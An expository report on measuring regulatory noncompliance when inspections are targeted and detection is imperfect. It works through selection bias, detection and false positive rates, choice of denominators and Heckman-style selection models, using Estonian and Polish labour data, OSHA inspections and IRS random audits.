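# Measuring regulatory noncompliance when inspections are selective and detection is imperfect

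## How a breach of a rule becomes a published violation rate

Regulatory noncompliance is conduct that breaks a rule enforced by a public authority, such as leaving wages off a tax return or storing raw meat above the permitted temperature. Most published figures on it come from inspections. Inspectors visit some of the places where a rule applies, and they notice and record some of the violations there. The *recorded violation rate* is the share of inspections in which they record a violation. The *prevalence* of violations is the true share of a defined population (all firms in a country, say, or all tax returns for a year) that breaks the rule. The two can differ greatly. Tax offices and labour inspectorates have faced this problem for decades, and it now also arises in measuring how often an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks a rule.

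*Why Do Individuals Evade Payroll and Income Taxation in Estonia?* (Kriz, Meriküll and colleagues, 2007) compared three sources on undeclared income. *Estimation of the Size of Informal Employment Based on Administrative Records* (Beręsewicz and Nikulin, 2019) summarises the results: 2.7% of respondents reported having no written contract, 14.4% of surveyed employees said they received pay under the table, and auditors found tax evasion by 66% of the individuals they audited.

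These figures measure different things in groups that were chosen differently. The 2.7% comes from the national Labour Force Survey of 2004 and counts employed people who worked under a verbal contract. Estonian law allowed such contracts only for jobs shorter than two weeks, and nearly everyone who reported one had held the job for more than a month, so Kriz and colleagues treat it as a sign of unreported work. The figure misses workers who had a proper contract for half their wage and received the rest in cash. The 14.4% comes from a smaller survey for the same year, in which 499 working people answered a direct question about "envelope wages", the Estonian term for undeclared pay; about 5% received them regularly and 9% sometimes. The 66% comes from 2,655 audits in 2002. The tax board audited people only after a tip-off or when it had some other reason for suspicion, and its auditors looked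 for every kind of evasion, including hidden wages.

Those 2,655 people made up 0.3% of Estonian taxpayers. Auditors had therefore established evasion for about 0.2% of all taxpayers and had audited almost nobody else. Even if every finding was right, the audits alone are consistent with any evasion rate from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

### Four steps

Suppose a Polish building firm hires a roofer and does not register him for social insurance. Four things must happen before this violation affects a published rate.

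The violation has to occur, and it can occur only if a rule covers the case. A *violation* here is conduct that breaks a stated rule, whether or not anyone notices or intends it. Poland's National Labour Inspectorate counts a person as illegally employed if he has no formal agreement or if the employer has not registered him for mandatory social security, so the roofer qualifies. Many statistics that look like violation rates cover more than violations. *Quantifying informality* (Franic and Horodnic, 2026), a paper for the European Labour Authority, describes work as informal either because the law does not cover it or because the employer ignores a law that does. Only the second is a violation. Georgia's statistics office, for example, put informal employment at 29.1% of non-agricultural employment in 2024, and its test counts a job as informal if the employee gets no paid sick leave. A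 reader can't treat 29.1% as the share of jobs in which an employer breaks the law without first checking what the law requires of each job.

Next, the inspectorate has to select the firm. In a *targeted inspection*, it chooses a firm because of a complaint, an accident, the firm's history or a risk score. In a *random audit*, it chooses firms at random, with a known probability. According to Beręsewicz and Nikulin, the Polish inspectorate targets its inspections using complaints, notices from other authorities, online forums and its inspectors' local knowledge, and it focuses on small employers and industries with many past irregularities. In 2016 it inspected about 3% of the roughly 870,000 registered firms. A roofer is much more likely to meet an inspector if a colleague has complained. If inspected firms break the rule at a different rate than uninspected ones, a violation rate computed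 from inspections alone has *selection bias*.

The inspector may still miss the violation, for example because the roofer is on another site that day or the foreman produces a contract signed the same morning. The *detection rate* is the share of existing violations that an inspection finds. In tax work, it usually means the share of unreported income that an examiner uncovers, which can be low. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) estimated it at about 50% for the average examiner at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An inspector can also record a violation by a compliant firm, perhaps because he has overlooked an exemption. The *false positive rate* is the share of compliant units recorded as violators.

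Last, the finding has to enter the record and stay there. The inspector must fill in the form and choose the right category, and the firm may object, appeal or go to court. The record can also omit details. Polish inspectors may examine employment documents up to three years back, but their reporting form has no field for the period, so Beręsewicz and Nikulin could not tell when the violations in their data occurred.

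### The basic formula

One line of algebra covers selection, detection and false findings together. Let q be the share of *inspected* units that are in violation, d the detection rate (here the share of violating units that the inspection catches) and f the false positive rate. The recorded violation rate R is then

R = d·q + f·(1 − q).

The term d·q stands for violators whom inspectors caught, and f·(1 − q) for compliant units that they wrongly cited. Prevalence affects the result only through q, and q depends as much on whom the agency chose to visit as on how firms behave.

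If 1,000 of 10,000 firms violate a rule, the prevalence is 10%. The agency inspects 500 firms and selects them well enough that 200 are violators, so the violation rate among inspected firms, q, is 40%. Inspectors catch half of these violators and accuse nobody falsely. They record 100 violations in 500 inspections, and the agency publishes a rate of 20%, which is twice the prevalence and half of q.

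Now suppose the agency targets violators less accurately, so that only 100 of the 500 inspected firms are violators. Inspectors again catch half of them, so they record 50 violations and the published rate is 10%. This matches the true prevalence only because two errors cancel. Violators are twice as common among the inspected firms as in the population, but inspectors miss half of them. If the agency then trains its inspectors to catch three-quarters of violators, the published rate rises to 15%, and a newspaper would probably report a rise in violations even though no firm has changed its conduct.

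False positives matter more when fewer of the inspected firms are violators. If f is 5%, inspectors in the well-aimed case wrongly record violations at 15 of the 300 compliant firms, which raises the published rate from 20% to 23%. If the agency instead picks its 500 firms at random, it can expect about 50 violators, of which inspectors catch 25, and 450 compliant firms, of which they wrongly record 22 or 23. The published rate is then about 9.5%, again close to the true rate, but nearly half of the recorded violations are false.

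Researchers often set f to zero. Feinstein does so in his model of tax audits, noting that the assumption agrees with IRS "folklore" and that it would be interesting to investigate how much it matters. Beręsewicz and Nikulin argue that Polish inspection records rest on labour law and so reflect true noncompliance. Setting f to zero seems a reasonable working assumption for a violation as plain as a missing registration. It is less safe for a rule that calls for judgement, and least safe where most inspected units comply.

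Someone who has only the published rate can turn the formula round:

q = (R − f) / (d − f).

With R at 20% and no false positives, q is 20% if inspectors catch everything, 40% if they catch half and 80% if they catch a quarter, so R alone cannot determine q. Statisticians call this a problem of *identification*: whether the data and the stated assumptions together can determine a quantity's value. Even if q were known, we would not know how the inspected firms compare with the rest.

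Polish inspectors found illegal employment at about 32% of the firms they visited in 2016. Beręsewicz and Nikulin modelled how the inspectorate selects firms and estimated that 5.7% of all registered firms employed someone illegally. Their estimate is fragile, since one variant of the model that they tried as a check gave 34%, and it would be unwise to treat 5.7% as the true rate. But they are surely right that the 32% found among inspected firms cannot be assumed to apply to Polish firms in general.

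### Units and denominators

So far this report has treated a firm as either in violation or not. But real firms are subject to many rules, and most rules apply many times a year. Suppose a firm is subject to fifty rules and breaks one of them, a duty to pay a premium for night work. Last year it ran 2,000 night shifts and failed to pay the $30 premium on ten of them. Its total wage bill was $600,000. An inspector visited four times and found the breach on one visit.

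| Counted per | Violations out of total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Inspection | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Rule | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Opportunity to violate (night shift) | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Dollar of wages | $300 of $600,000 | 0.05% |

All five rates describe the same conduct correctly, but they suit different purposes. An inspectorate that wants to know how many employers need a visit should count firms. A treasury will care about dollars. Violations per opportunity is usually the fairest rate for comparing a corner shop with a supermarket chain, because the chain has thousands more opportunities to break the rule. It is also the hardest rate to obtain, because someone has to count every opportunity that didn't lead to a violation, and inspectors rarely do.

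Rates per firm rise steeply with the number of rules. If a firm has a 2% chance of breaking each of fifty rules, independently, the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A critic of the industry could then correctly say that nearly two thirds of firms break the law, while the industry's trade association could correctly say that firms comply with 98% of their obligations. Rates per firm also rise with the length of the period covered, since a firm is more likely to have broken some rule within three years than on the day of a visit.

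In published work, the choice of unit regularly changes the violation rate by a factor of two or more. The Polish inspectorate visited 26,261 companies with 161,927 workers in 2016, and 21,285 of those workers were illegally employed. The same inspections give a violation rate of 13% for workers and 32% for firms.

Franic and Horodnic give two rates for undeclared work computed by Belgium's Social Information and Investigation Service, which pools the reports of several inspectorates. The first is the share of inspections that revealed undeclared work. The second, which the service calls the "rate of undeclared work", is the share of all infringements found by inspectors that were for undeclared work. The first rate is 20% in construction and 18% in transport, while the second is 34% in construction and 67% in transport. The second rate makes transport look twice as bad as construction, but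 its calculation doesn't include the number of firms or workers. If transport inspectors began to record twice as many infringements of other kinds, the 67% would fall to about 50% even if there were no less undeclared work.

Noncompliance can also be measured in money. Feinstein used returns from an IRS programme of unusually thorough audits, weighted to represent American taxpayers. Examiners found understated taxable income on 66% of the 1982 returns, and the average understatement across all returns, including the correct ones, was $1,001. The 66% does not show how much income was understated, because it counts a return that is wrong by a few dollars the same as one that hides a large sum. The Estonian figure was also 66%, but this is a coincidence, since the Estonian board picked people it suspected, while the American returns came from a stratified random sample, which draws returns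 at random within groups.

Even the wording of a survey question can change the unit. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *According to a shadow economy survey, the number of people* (2026) has two figures on envelope wages from one set of about 1,200 respondents: 4% of wage earners received them in 2025, and 23% of respondents knew someone who did. The answers need not conflict. If 4% were the true share and recipients were spread evenly through the population, a respondent who knew how six or seven wage earners received their pay would have about a 23% chance of knowing at least one recipient. (Whether people answer such questions honestly is a separate matter.)

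Comparisons between agencies have the same problem on a larger scale. Franic and Horodnic note that statistical offices tend to express hidden activity as a share of gross domestic product, tax administrations as a share of the tax they collect, and labour authorities as a share of employment. A country with many small undeclared jobs will have a high rate on the labour authority's measure and a much lower one on the tax administration's.

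### Findings, legal determinations and intent

An inspector's finding is one official's judgement that a firm broke a rule, while a legal determination comes from a body with the power to settle the question, usually after the firm has had a chance to respond. Agencies may base published rates on either, and the choice changes the result. In the example above, inspectors recorded 100 violations in 500 inspections. If firms contest 20 of these and win 10 cases, the rate is 20% based on the inspectors' findings and 18% after the appeals.

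The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Some findings are dismissed because the inspector was wrong, and removing them lowers the false positive rate. Others are dismissed because a witness has left the country or a deadline has passed, which removes a real violation from the record. Both d and f in the formula therefore depend on when in the procedure the agency counts. Court cases also take time, and Franic and Horodnic list them among the reasons large audit campaigns are so slow and expensive that agencies seldom use them for measurement.

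None of this shows whether anyone meant to break the rule. "Evasion" in ordinary speech implies intent, but an examiner who finds $1,000 missing from a return can often only guess at the motive. Feinstein's 66% includes every understatement that examiners detected, so it presumably includes many arithmetic slips and honest misreadings of the tax code as well as fraud. It would be a mistake to cite it as the share of Americans who cheat.

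Envelope wages show how hard it can be to tell deliberate breaches from others. In the Estonian survey for 2004, 45% of those who received such wages were unhappy with the arrangement, and many said that they would lose their job if they refused. In the 2026 survey, recipients gave two reasons about equally often: they did not wish to pay tax to the state, or the employer had not offered official wages. The head of the tax audit department at the Estonian Tax and Customs Board added that many people do not know that they must declare the income themselves when the employer fails to pay the tax. The same tax is missing from the records whether an employee deliberately hides income, gives in to the employer or has never heard of the duty. All three cases count as violations under the definition used here. To count only deliberate breaches, an agency needs separate evidence of what the person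 knew.

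## How targeted inspections distort the rate

How far targeted inspections distort the violation rate depends on one ratio: a violator's chance of an inspection divided by a compliant firm's chance.

### The odds rule

Let p be the prevalence, a the probability that the agency inspects a given violator and b the probability that it inspects a given compliant firm. Among N firms it then inspects about a·p·N violators and b·(1 − p)·N compliant firms. Dividing the number of violators by the number of compliant firms gives the odds of violation among inspected firms:

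q / (1 − q) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

As before, q is the true violation rate among inspected firms, including violations that inspectors miss. The odds of violation among inspected firms equal the odds in the population times the selection ratio, a/b.

In the example from the previous section, 1,000 of 10,000 firms violate a rule, and the agency inspects 200 violators and 300 compliant firms. A violator's chance of inspection is 200/1,000, or 20%, and a compliant firm's is 300/9,000, or 3.3%, so the selection ratio is 6. Multiplying the population odds of 1 to 9 by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9 among inspected firms. That is a violation rate of 6/15, or 40%, which matches the 200 violators among the 500 firms inspected. If the agency targets less accurately and inspects 100 violators and 400 compliant firms, the ratio is 2.25 and the rate is 20%. In a random audit the ratio is 1, and the rate equals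 the 10% prevalence apart from chance variation.

Because the formula does not include the number of inspections, an agency that doubles its inspections but keeps its selection ratio at 6 gets the same wrong rate with a smaller margin of error. The distortion is proportionally largest for rare violations. With a ratio of 6, a prevalence of 2% becomes a rate of 11% among inspected firms, while a prevalence of 50% becomes 86%. If violators are less likely than compliant firms to be inspected, the ratio is below 1 and the rate among inspected firms is lower than the prevalence.

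### How inspections begin

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, recorded 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025, according to its enforcement summary. Of these, 46% were "programmed" inspections, which OSHA planned under programmes aimed at known hazards such as falls or silica dust. Another 22% followed complaints, 20% followed referrals, 3% followed deaths or catastrophes, and the rest had other triggers. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2023) defines a complaint as one made by a current employee or an employee representative. A referral comes from another source, such as an OSHA officer who reports a hazard.

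OSHA prioritizes inspections by urgency. According to the Department of Labor's *20th Century OSHA Enforcement Data*, inspectors go first to places where workers face immediate danger, then to deaths and to accidents that hospitalized three or more workers, and then to complaints and referrals. Follow-up and programmed inspections have lower priority. When government shutdowns and budget trouble disrupted the agency in the mid-1990s, accident inspections held steady at about 1,100 to 1,200 a year, while programmed inspections fell from almost 21,000 to fewer than 10,000.

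A change in the mix of programmed and other visits can change the recorded rate even when no firm changes its conduct. Suppose programmed visits find violations 50% of the time and all other visits find them 70% of the time. If the programmed share of visits drops from 50% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 60% to 62%.

OSHA's summary doesn't give violation rates by type of inspection, so the rates have to come from older, less complete sources. In its performance report for fiscal year 1996, OSHA (1997) said that nearly half of programmed inspections identified significant hazards, as did more than 60% of those in manufacturing. The share was highest, at 74.6%, for consultation visits, which employers request, presumably when they already suspect a problem.

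The evidence on complaints is mixed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed complaint cases in 1979 and judged that about 80% did not appear to involve serious hazards or violations. Complaint inspections did better by the early 2000s. ISHN's *What's the problem?*, a trade magazine article on a later GAO study, reports that inspectors found serious violations at half of the worksites they visited, both after complaints and under high-risk targeting. According to EHS Today's *Report OSHA complaint system should be improved*, OSHA told GAO that complaint inspections found serious violations more often than programmed inspections did.

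Screening probably explains part of the change since 1979. A 2004 GAO report described how OSHA sends inspectors mainly when a complaint alleges serious hazards and handles milder complaints by telephone and fax. OSHA handled about two thirds of all complaints that way in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The rate for complaint inspections therefore depends on both who complains and which complaints OSHA's staff choose to investigate on site.

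Risk targeting can be imprecise. For most of its history, OSHA relied on data about whole industries, and inspectors frequently ended up at businesses with low injury rates, according to the Department of Labor's history. In 1999 the agency began to target individual workplaces by their own injury records. A better risk score raises the selection ratio and therefore the recorded violation rate. The timing of inspections can also affect the rate. According to CLEAR's *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis*, a review for the Department of Labor, OSHA began in 1978 to inspect firms earlier in the year if they were more likely to be unsafe. Under such a schedule, the violation rate could fall between spring and autumn without any improvement in safety.

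### When targeting lowers the rate

Targeting does not always exaggerate noncompliance, and construction in the United States is a counterexample. A Supreme Court ruling obliges OSHA to choose its planned inspections by neutral criteria. The agency therefore drew construction sites at random from a commercial database of projects, as Weil (2004) explains in *Making OSHA Inspections More Effective*. Before the draw, local offices could remove small projects, and most did. OSHA counted one inspection for each contractor on a site, so a visit to a large site added more to an office's total.

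This steered inspectors towards large contractors, which complied better than the rest of the industry. In 1993 inspectors found at least one violation in 51% of inspections of the country's largest contractors and in almost 69% of all other construction inspections. The 69% is also a rate among inspected firms, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The more visits went to big sites, the lower the recorded violation rate for construction as a whole.

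A change in record-keeping then pushed the rate the other way. From October 1994, inspectors who found no violations at a construction site with a good safety programme filled in a form only for the general contractor. The Department of Labor notes that this reduced the number of reported inspections. It must also have raised the violation rate per inspection, because a clean site with five subcontractors now counted as one clean inspection instead of six.

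Complaints can miss the worst employers. Weil observes that many workers do not know their rights or fear discrimination if they use them, and that immigrants, younger workers and those on small non-union sites often stay silent. Suppose someone complains at 1% of violating firms, where people are afraid, and at 2% of compliant firms, where people report conditions that turn out to be legal. If the agency inspects after every complaint, the selection ratio is 0.5. If 10% of all firms are violating, then only about 5% of inspected firms are.

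Complaints also depend on labour relations. In 2000 GAO found that complaints, deaths or catastrophes had prompted 68% of OSHA's inspections at workplaces with labour unrest, compared with about 27% of all OSHA inspections. Unions had organised 76% of these workplaces, but GAO did not find that unionised workplaces in general were more likely to have a complaint inspection.

The reason for a visit also limits what the inspector looks at. Under OSHA's policy, as GAO described it in 2004, an inspector responding to a complaint checks only the subject of the complaint and any hazards in plain sight. One OSHA officer said that employees might complain about too few toilets and not mention a machine that could seriously injure them.

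*The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison of inspection types. It covers 23,499 inspections of manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2002 in which OSHA cited a serious violation of at least one of 91 common standards, and tracks whether inspectors cited the same standard again at the same plant over the next ten years.

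| Type of later inspection | Covered the whole workplace | Cited the same safety standard again | Cited the same health standard again | Cited any "Repeat" violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed | 71% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 2% |
| Complaint | 10% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 3% |
| Follow-up | 6% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 15% |

(The two middle columns are averages across standards, with safety standards checked in safety inspections and health standards in health inspections. The first and last columns cover manufacturing inspections more broadly.)

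Follow-up visits have the lowest rates in the middle columns. On these visits, an inspector returns to a plant to check whether the employer has fixed the violations from an earlier inspection, and usually the employer has. The visits' narrow scope must also lower the rate, since a standard that OSHA cited years ago may concern a part of the plant the inspector never enters. For this reason, Mendeloff and colleagues regard programmed inspections as better evidence on compliance.

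The ranking reverses in the last column. OSHA can cite a Repeat violation only where it cited the same standard within the previous three years (five since 2008). Every plant that gets a follow-up has a recent citation, but many plants on a programmed list don't. OSHA also directs many follow-ups at employers who failed to report that they had fixed the problem. Depending on the column, American manufacturers look either three times or one-seventh as compliant in follow-ups as in programmed safety inspections.

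### Bounds that need no model

Poland's labour inspectorate faces the same difficulty with its single figure for 2016. However it chose the firms it visited, the prevalence is

p = s·q + (1 − s)·u

where s is the share of firms inspected and u is the unknown violation rate among the rest. Here s is 3% and q, the share of inspected firms with illegal employment, is 32%. If no uninspected firm employs anyone illegally, p is 0.03 × 0.32, or about 1%. If they all do, it is about 98%. The gap between these worst-case bounds is always 1 − s, whatever the inspectors find, so only more inspections or an added assumption can narrow it.

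If we assume that inspected firms violate at least as often as uninspected ones, u cannot exceed q, and the prevalence is at most 32%. This assumption seems reasonable for an inspectorate that acts on complaints and past irregularities, though the American construction sites show that it can fail.

These bounds assume that inspectors find every violation at the firms they visit and make no false accusations. If inspectors miss some illegal workers, the lower bound of 1% still holds because the violators they did find are real, but the upper bound of 32% no longer holds because the true rate among inspected firms is higher than the recorded rate.

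### Reweighting by known characteristics

Analysts often get from a range to a single number by correcting for visible differences between inspected and uninspected firms. They estimate each firm's chance of inspection from its size, industry and location, then weight each inspected firm by one divided by that chance. An inspected shop that had a 1% chance then represents 100 shops, and an inspected building firm that had a 10% chance represents ten.

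Reweighting the inspected firms to match the full population corrects the rate if the agency chose at random among firms with the same known features. Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 firms, half of them builders and half shops, with violation rates of 16% and 4%. It inspects 400 builders and 100 shops, picked at random within each industry. It can expect to visit 64 violating builders and 4 violating shops, which gives a raw rate of 13.6% among inspected firms. Weighting the two industries equally, because each makes up half of all firms, brings the estimate back to the true 10%.

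Reweighting by industry fails when inspectors know something that the analyst doesn't. If tips lead them to 180 violators among the 400 builders they inspect and 20 among the 100 shops, the raw rate is 40%, and weighting the two industries equally lowers it only to 32.5%. Most of the selection happens within each industry, and the weights correct only for selection between industries.

Poland seems to be a case of this kind. Beręsewicz and Nikulin reweighted the inspection results by industry, firm size, district and complaints, which raised the estimate from 32.0% to 34.5%. Adjusting for firm size could hardly have changed the estimate much. In their data, inspectors found illegal employment at about 31% of inspected firms with up to nine employees and 39% of those with 10 to 49. Small firms are somewhat underrepresented among inspected firms, but applying these rates to the country's actual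 mix of firm sizes gives a total close to the original 32.0%. If inspectors choose individual firms because of tips, these characteristics do not capture it.

### The Polish selection model

To account for selection based on unrecorded information, Beręsewicz and Nikulin used a *sample selection model*, a type of model that the economist James Heckman set out in 1979. It uses two equations to jointly model which firms are inspected and whether they comply.

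One equation gives each firm an inspection score based on its industry, its size, its district and the number of complaints per company in that district, plus an error term for factors missing from the data, such as a tip from a former employee. The inspectorate visits the firm if this score is above zero. The other equation gives each firm an illegal employment score based on its industry, its size, local unemployment and a second error term. If this score is above zero, the firm employs at least one person illegally.

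The two error terms may be correlated. A firm that pays unregistered workers in cash is also likely to be reported, so an unrecorded reason for inspection tends to go with an unrecorded tendency to violate. If the correlation were zero, reweighting would be enough. Each firm in the data belongs to one of three groups: not inspected, inspected and compliant, or inspected and in violation. The researchers chose the values for both equations and the correlation that made the observed numbers in these groups most likely. They then used the second equation to predict the probability of illegal employment for every firm in the country, inspected or not, and averaged these probabilities.

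The correlation is hard to estimate because nobody has observed the conduct of uninspected firms. The model needs an *instrument*, something that affects the chance of an inspection but has no other connection with violations. For example, two districts might have 1,000 firms each. In the first, the local office inspects 20 firms and finds 12 violators, a rate of 60%. In the second, it inspects 100 and finds 30, a rate of 30%. If firms in the two districts behave alike, the rate must be lower in the second because inspectors there also visited firms they suspected less. How quickly the rate falls as inspections increase indicates how strongly inspectors select for violators, and a statistician can use this to project what they would find if they visited all 1,000 firms. But if the first district has more violators, the difference in rates can't be used to measure selection.

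Beręsewicz and Nikulin used Poland's 380 districts and the complaint figures as instruments. Their preferred version of the model gives the estimate of 5.7%, or about 49,400 firms, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 7.1%. (A table in the paper labels the same limits "5%" and "95%", which would make it a 90% interval.) If the estimate is right, inspectors visited about 17% of the illegal employers they could have found and 2% of the other firms, a selection ratio of about eight. That ratio is plausible for an office that works from complaints and local knowledge.

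The interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the model is correct. The researchers had to assume the shape of the link between the two error terms, which statisticians describe with a function called a copula. They tried five copulas, and the estimates ran from 3.1% to 11.5%. The data barely distinguish among the five, whose scores on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit on which lower is better, lie between 249,473 and 249,483.

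The choice of instrument matters more. In the variant that gave 34%, Beręsewicz and Nikulin let the district affect illegal employment as well as inspection. A second variant left the district out of the inspection equation and gave nearly the same result, which they took as support for their instrument. This is unconvincing, because both variants drop the assumption that the district has no effect on violations, and both give an estimate six times as high as the preferred model's. The first variant also has an AIC of 248,208, an improvement more than a hundred times as large as the differences they used to choose their copula. Illegal employment seems to vary between districts for reasons other than industry, size and unemployment.

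The 34% estimate is not a credible replacement. It depends on the assumed shape of the errors and on the complaint figures as its only instrument, and districts with more violations probably have more complaints. It would also mean that the inspectorate, despite its tips and local knowledge, did slightly worse at finding violations than random selection would have. The prevalence is very likely below 32%, but the Polish records do not show how far below.

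The model also has no equation for detection and treats every inspected firm without a finding as compliant. At best, 5.7% is the share of firms where inspectors would have recorded illegal employment if they had visited every firm. If inspectors notice it at only half of the firms where it exists, the prevalence is 11.4%. The study also covers only Polish citizens in current jobs at registered firms.

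Beręsewicz and Nikulin find their result plausible partly because surveys give similar numbers. In one survey, 4.5% of employees had no written contract, and in another, 7.4% of economically active people worked without a formal agreement. This similarity is weak support because the surveys measure shares of people, and a share of firms can be well above or below a share of workers.

### Feedback from past findings

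Targeting also shapes the data that agencies use for later targeting. One of the Polish inspectorate's criteria is to visit the industries with the most irregularities in previous years. Suppose two industries each have 5,000 firms, 10% of which are in violation. The inspectorate happens to make 300 visits in the first and 200 in the second, choosing firms at random within each, and finds about 30 and 20 violators. The rate per visit is the same, but the count is higher in the first industry because it received more visits. If the inspectorate uses the count to set its targets and moves 50 visits a year from the second industry to the first, it will stop inspecting the second after four years. Its records will then contain no new violations there, which could easily be mistaken for compliance.

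Past findings also affect what happens during a visit. OSHA inspectors read a plant's file before they arrive and know which standards earlier inspectors cited. Mendeloff and colleagues found that plants tended to have more repeat citations for standards covering more dangerous hazards and, in safety inspections, also for standards that had drawn higher penalties. They had expected employers to take more care over these violations, and suspect that inspectors look harder for them.

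Repeatedly inspecting the same places can also lower the recorded rate, because inspections change behaviour. Studies reviewed by Mendeloff and colleagues found that OSHA tends to return to plants with many violations, and that inspectors find only about half as many on the second inspection as on the first. An agency that keeps returning to the same places therefore finds fewer violations than it would elsewhere. In the period that Weil studied, large American construction firms had an average of 19 inspections each, and some had more than 100. Compliance on a given site rose only from 74% at the first inspection to about 80% after eight. When OSHA surveyed its offices in 2003, about a third agreed that their lists repeatedly produced the same contractors.

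Firms can also distort the data used to target inspections. Weil cites research by John Ruser and Robert Smith, who found that firms under-reported injuries when OSHA used their reports to decide whom to inspect. A risk score built on such reports steers inspectors away from the firms that conceal the most.

### The case for targeting

An enforcement agency has good reason to accept these distortions, because its main task is to find violations and get them corrected, and targeting usually finds more of them per visit. In the 10,000-firm example, well-targeted inspections reach four times as many violators as random ones. Weil reports a 1999 study by Knut Ringen, which similarly found that in construction, inspections after complaints or deaths were more likely to find violations than those from the neutral list. Some OSHA field managers told Ringen that they got "too little bang for the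 buck" from the list.

OSHA's report for 1996 uses the agency's hit rate, the share of inspections that find significant hazards, to judge whether the agency is sending its inspectors to the right places, so a high rate counts as success. To a newspaper reader, the same rate would look like evidence of dangerous workplaces. If it rises from 50% to 60%, inspectors may have chosen better or employers may have become more careless, and the rate alone doesn't show which. An agency that also wants to know how common noncompliance is needs to inspect some firms at random, and where most firms comply, most of those inspections will find nothing.

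## What random inspections measure, and at what cost

An agency that chooses firms at random does not use what it knows about where violations are likely. In return, the true violation rate among the firms it inspects differs from the rate among all firms only by chance.

### Why a lottery removes selection bias

The simplest lottery gives every firm the same chance of inspection. Agencies often give some firms a higher chance than others. This causes no bias if they know each firm's chance, no chance is zero, and they weight each inspected firm by one divided by its chance. The previous section described the same reweighting, but here the agency sets the chances itself instead of estimating them.

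A violating firm enters the count with probability π, its chance of inspection, and when it does, it counts as 1/π firms. Over many draws it adds π × 1/π = 1 on average, which is what one violator should add. The same holds for every other violator, whatever its reasons for breaking the rule, so the estimated number of violators is right on average. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

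Random selection doesn't correct for missed violations or false accusations. If inspectors catch half of the violators they inspect and accuse nobody falsely, the measured prevalence will be half the true prevalence.

### Strata and weights

In *stratified sampling*, an agency divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose it oversees 9,000 low-risk firms and 1,000 high-risk firms. It inspects 100 of each and finds 2 violators among the low-risk firms and 30 among the high-risk.

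The 200 inspections found 32 violators, 2 among low-risk firms and 30 among high-risk firms, for an unweighted rate of 16%. But each low-risk firm in the sample represents 90 firms, and each high-risk firm represents only ten. The estimated number of violators is therefore 2 × 90 + 30 × 10 = 480 out of 10,000 firms, or 4.8%. The unweighted rate is too high because the sample overrepresents high-risk firms, as targeted inspections do.

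The weights also show where the estimate is fragile. One more violator among the high-risk firms would raise it from 4.8% to 4.9%, while one more among the low-risk firms would raise it to 5.7%. How the agency divides its 200 inspections therefore affects both how many violators it catches and how precisely it knows the prevalence. If the true rates are 2% and 30%, the choices look roughly like this:

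| Low-risk inspections | High-risk inspections | Violators found, on average | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 10 | ±2.7 points |
| 147 | 53 | 19 | ±2.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | ±2.6 points |
| 20 | 180 | 54 | ±5.6 points |

Moving some inspections to the high-risk firms triples the number of violators found and does not reduce the precision of the estimate. But moving nearly all of them doubles the margin of error, because the estimate for 9,000 firms then depends on 20 visits.

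### How many inspections a precise rate takes

For a simple random sample, the number of inspections needed for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

If the prevalence of noncompliance is 1% and the agency wants to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points, it needs about 9,500 random inspections. To halve the margin to 0.1 points, it would need four times as many. Population size hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the population, so a small country needs nearly as many inspections as a large one.

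Rare violations take more inspections to measure with the same relative precision. A margin of 0.2 percentage points on a violation rate of 1% is a fifth of the rate. If the rate is 10%, a fifth is 2 points, and about 860 inspections are enough to reach that margin.

Violations may exist even when an agency finds none. If the prevalence is p, the chance of finding none in n inspections is (1 − p)^n. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. After 300 clean inspections, the prevalence could still be 1%. If inspectors catch only half of violators, it could be 2%.

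### The National Research Program

The largest body of experience with random audits comes from American income tax. Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, describes the older scheme, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. About every three years, the IRS intensively audited a stratified random sample of roughly 50,000 individual returns. The last round covered tax year 1988. By comparison, the IRS did more than 700,000 ordinary, targeted audits of individuals a year when Erard wrote.

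Its successor, the National Research Program (NRP), started with tax year 2001. *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (Risler, Fieman and colleagues, 2022) puts the first sample at about 45,000 returns. The IRS included extra high-income returns so that researchers could draw conclusions about small groups, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program provides tax gap measure*. Starting with tax year 2006, the IRS sampled about 14,000 returns a year and pooled several years to get similar precision.

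The IRS does not check every line of every return it draws. In a step called classification, staff first compare the return with the documents that employers, banks and others have filed about the taxpayer. They list the items an examiner must check, always including those that no outside document can confirm. If a simple return agrees with the documents and staff think it unlikely that anything is missing, they accept it without contacting the taxpayer. Returns with a few simple issues go to an examination by post and telephone. For the rest, an examiner meets the taxpayer, sometimes at the taxpayer's place of business, and can add issues that come up. These random audits cover more of the return than ordinary ones do.

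Classification saves money and spares many honest people an audit, but it can also let violations through. A nurse whose wages match her employer's statement, and who also earns undeclared cash from tutoring, could easily pass. The lottery selected her fairly, and the IRS would still record her return as correct. (It later adds an estimate of the income that its examiners missed.)

Random audits also find errors that targeted audits are not designed to find. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) analysed NRP results for the roughly 21.5 million taxpayers a year who reported income from their own business in 2014 and 2015. About 65% had understated that income, by an average of $13,500, and 28% had reported it correctly. The other 7.5% had overstated it, by an average of $3,500. An agency that selects returns for their expected revenue would rarely audit this last group.

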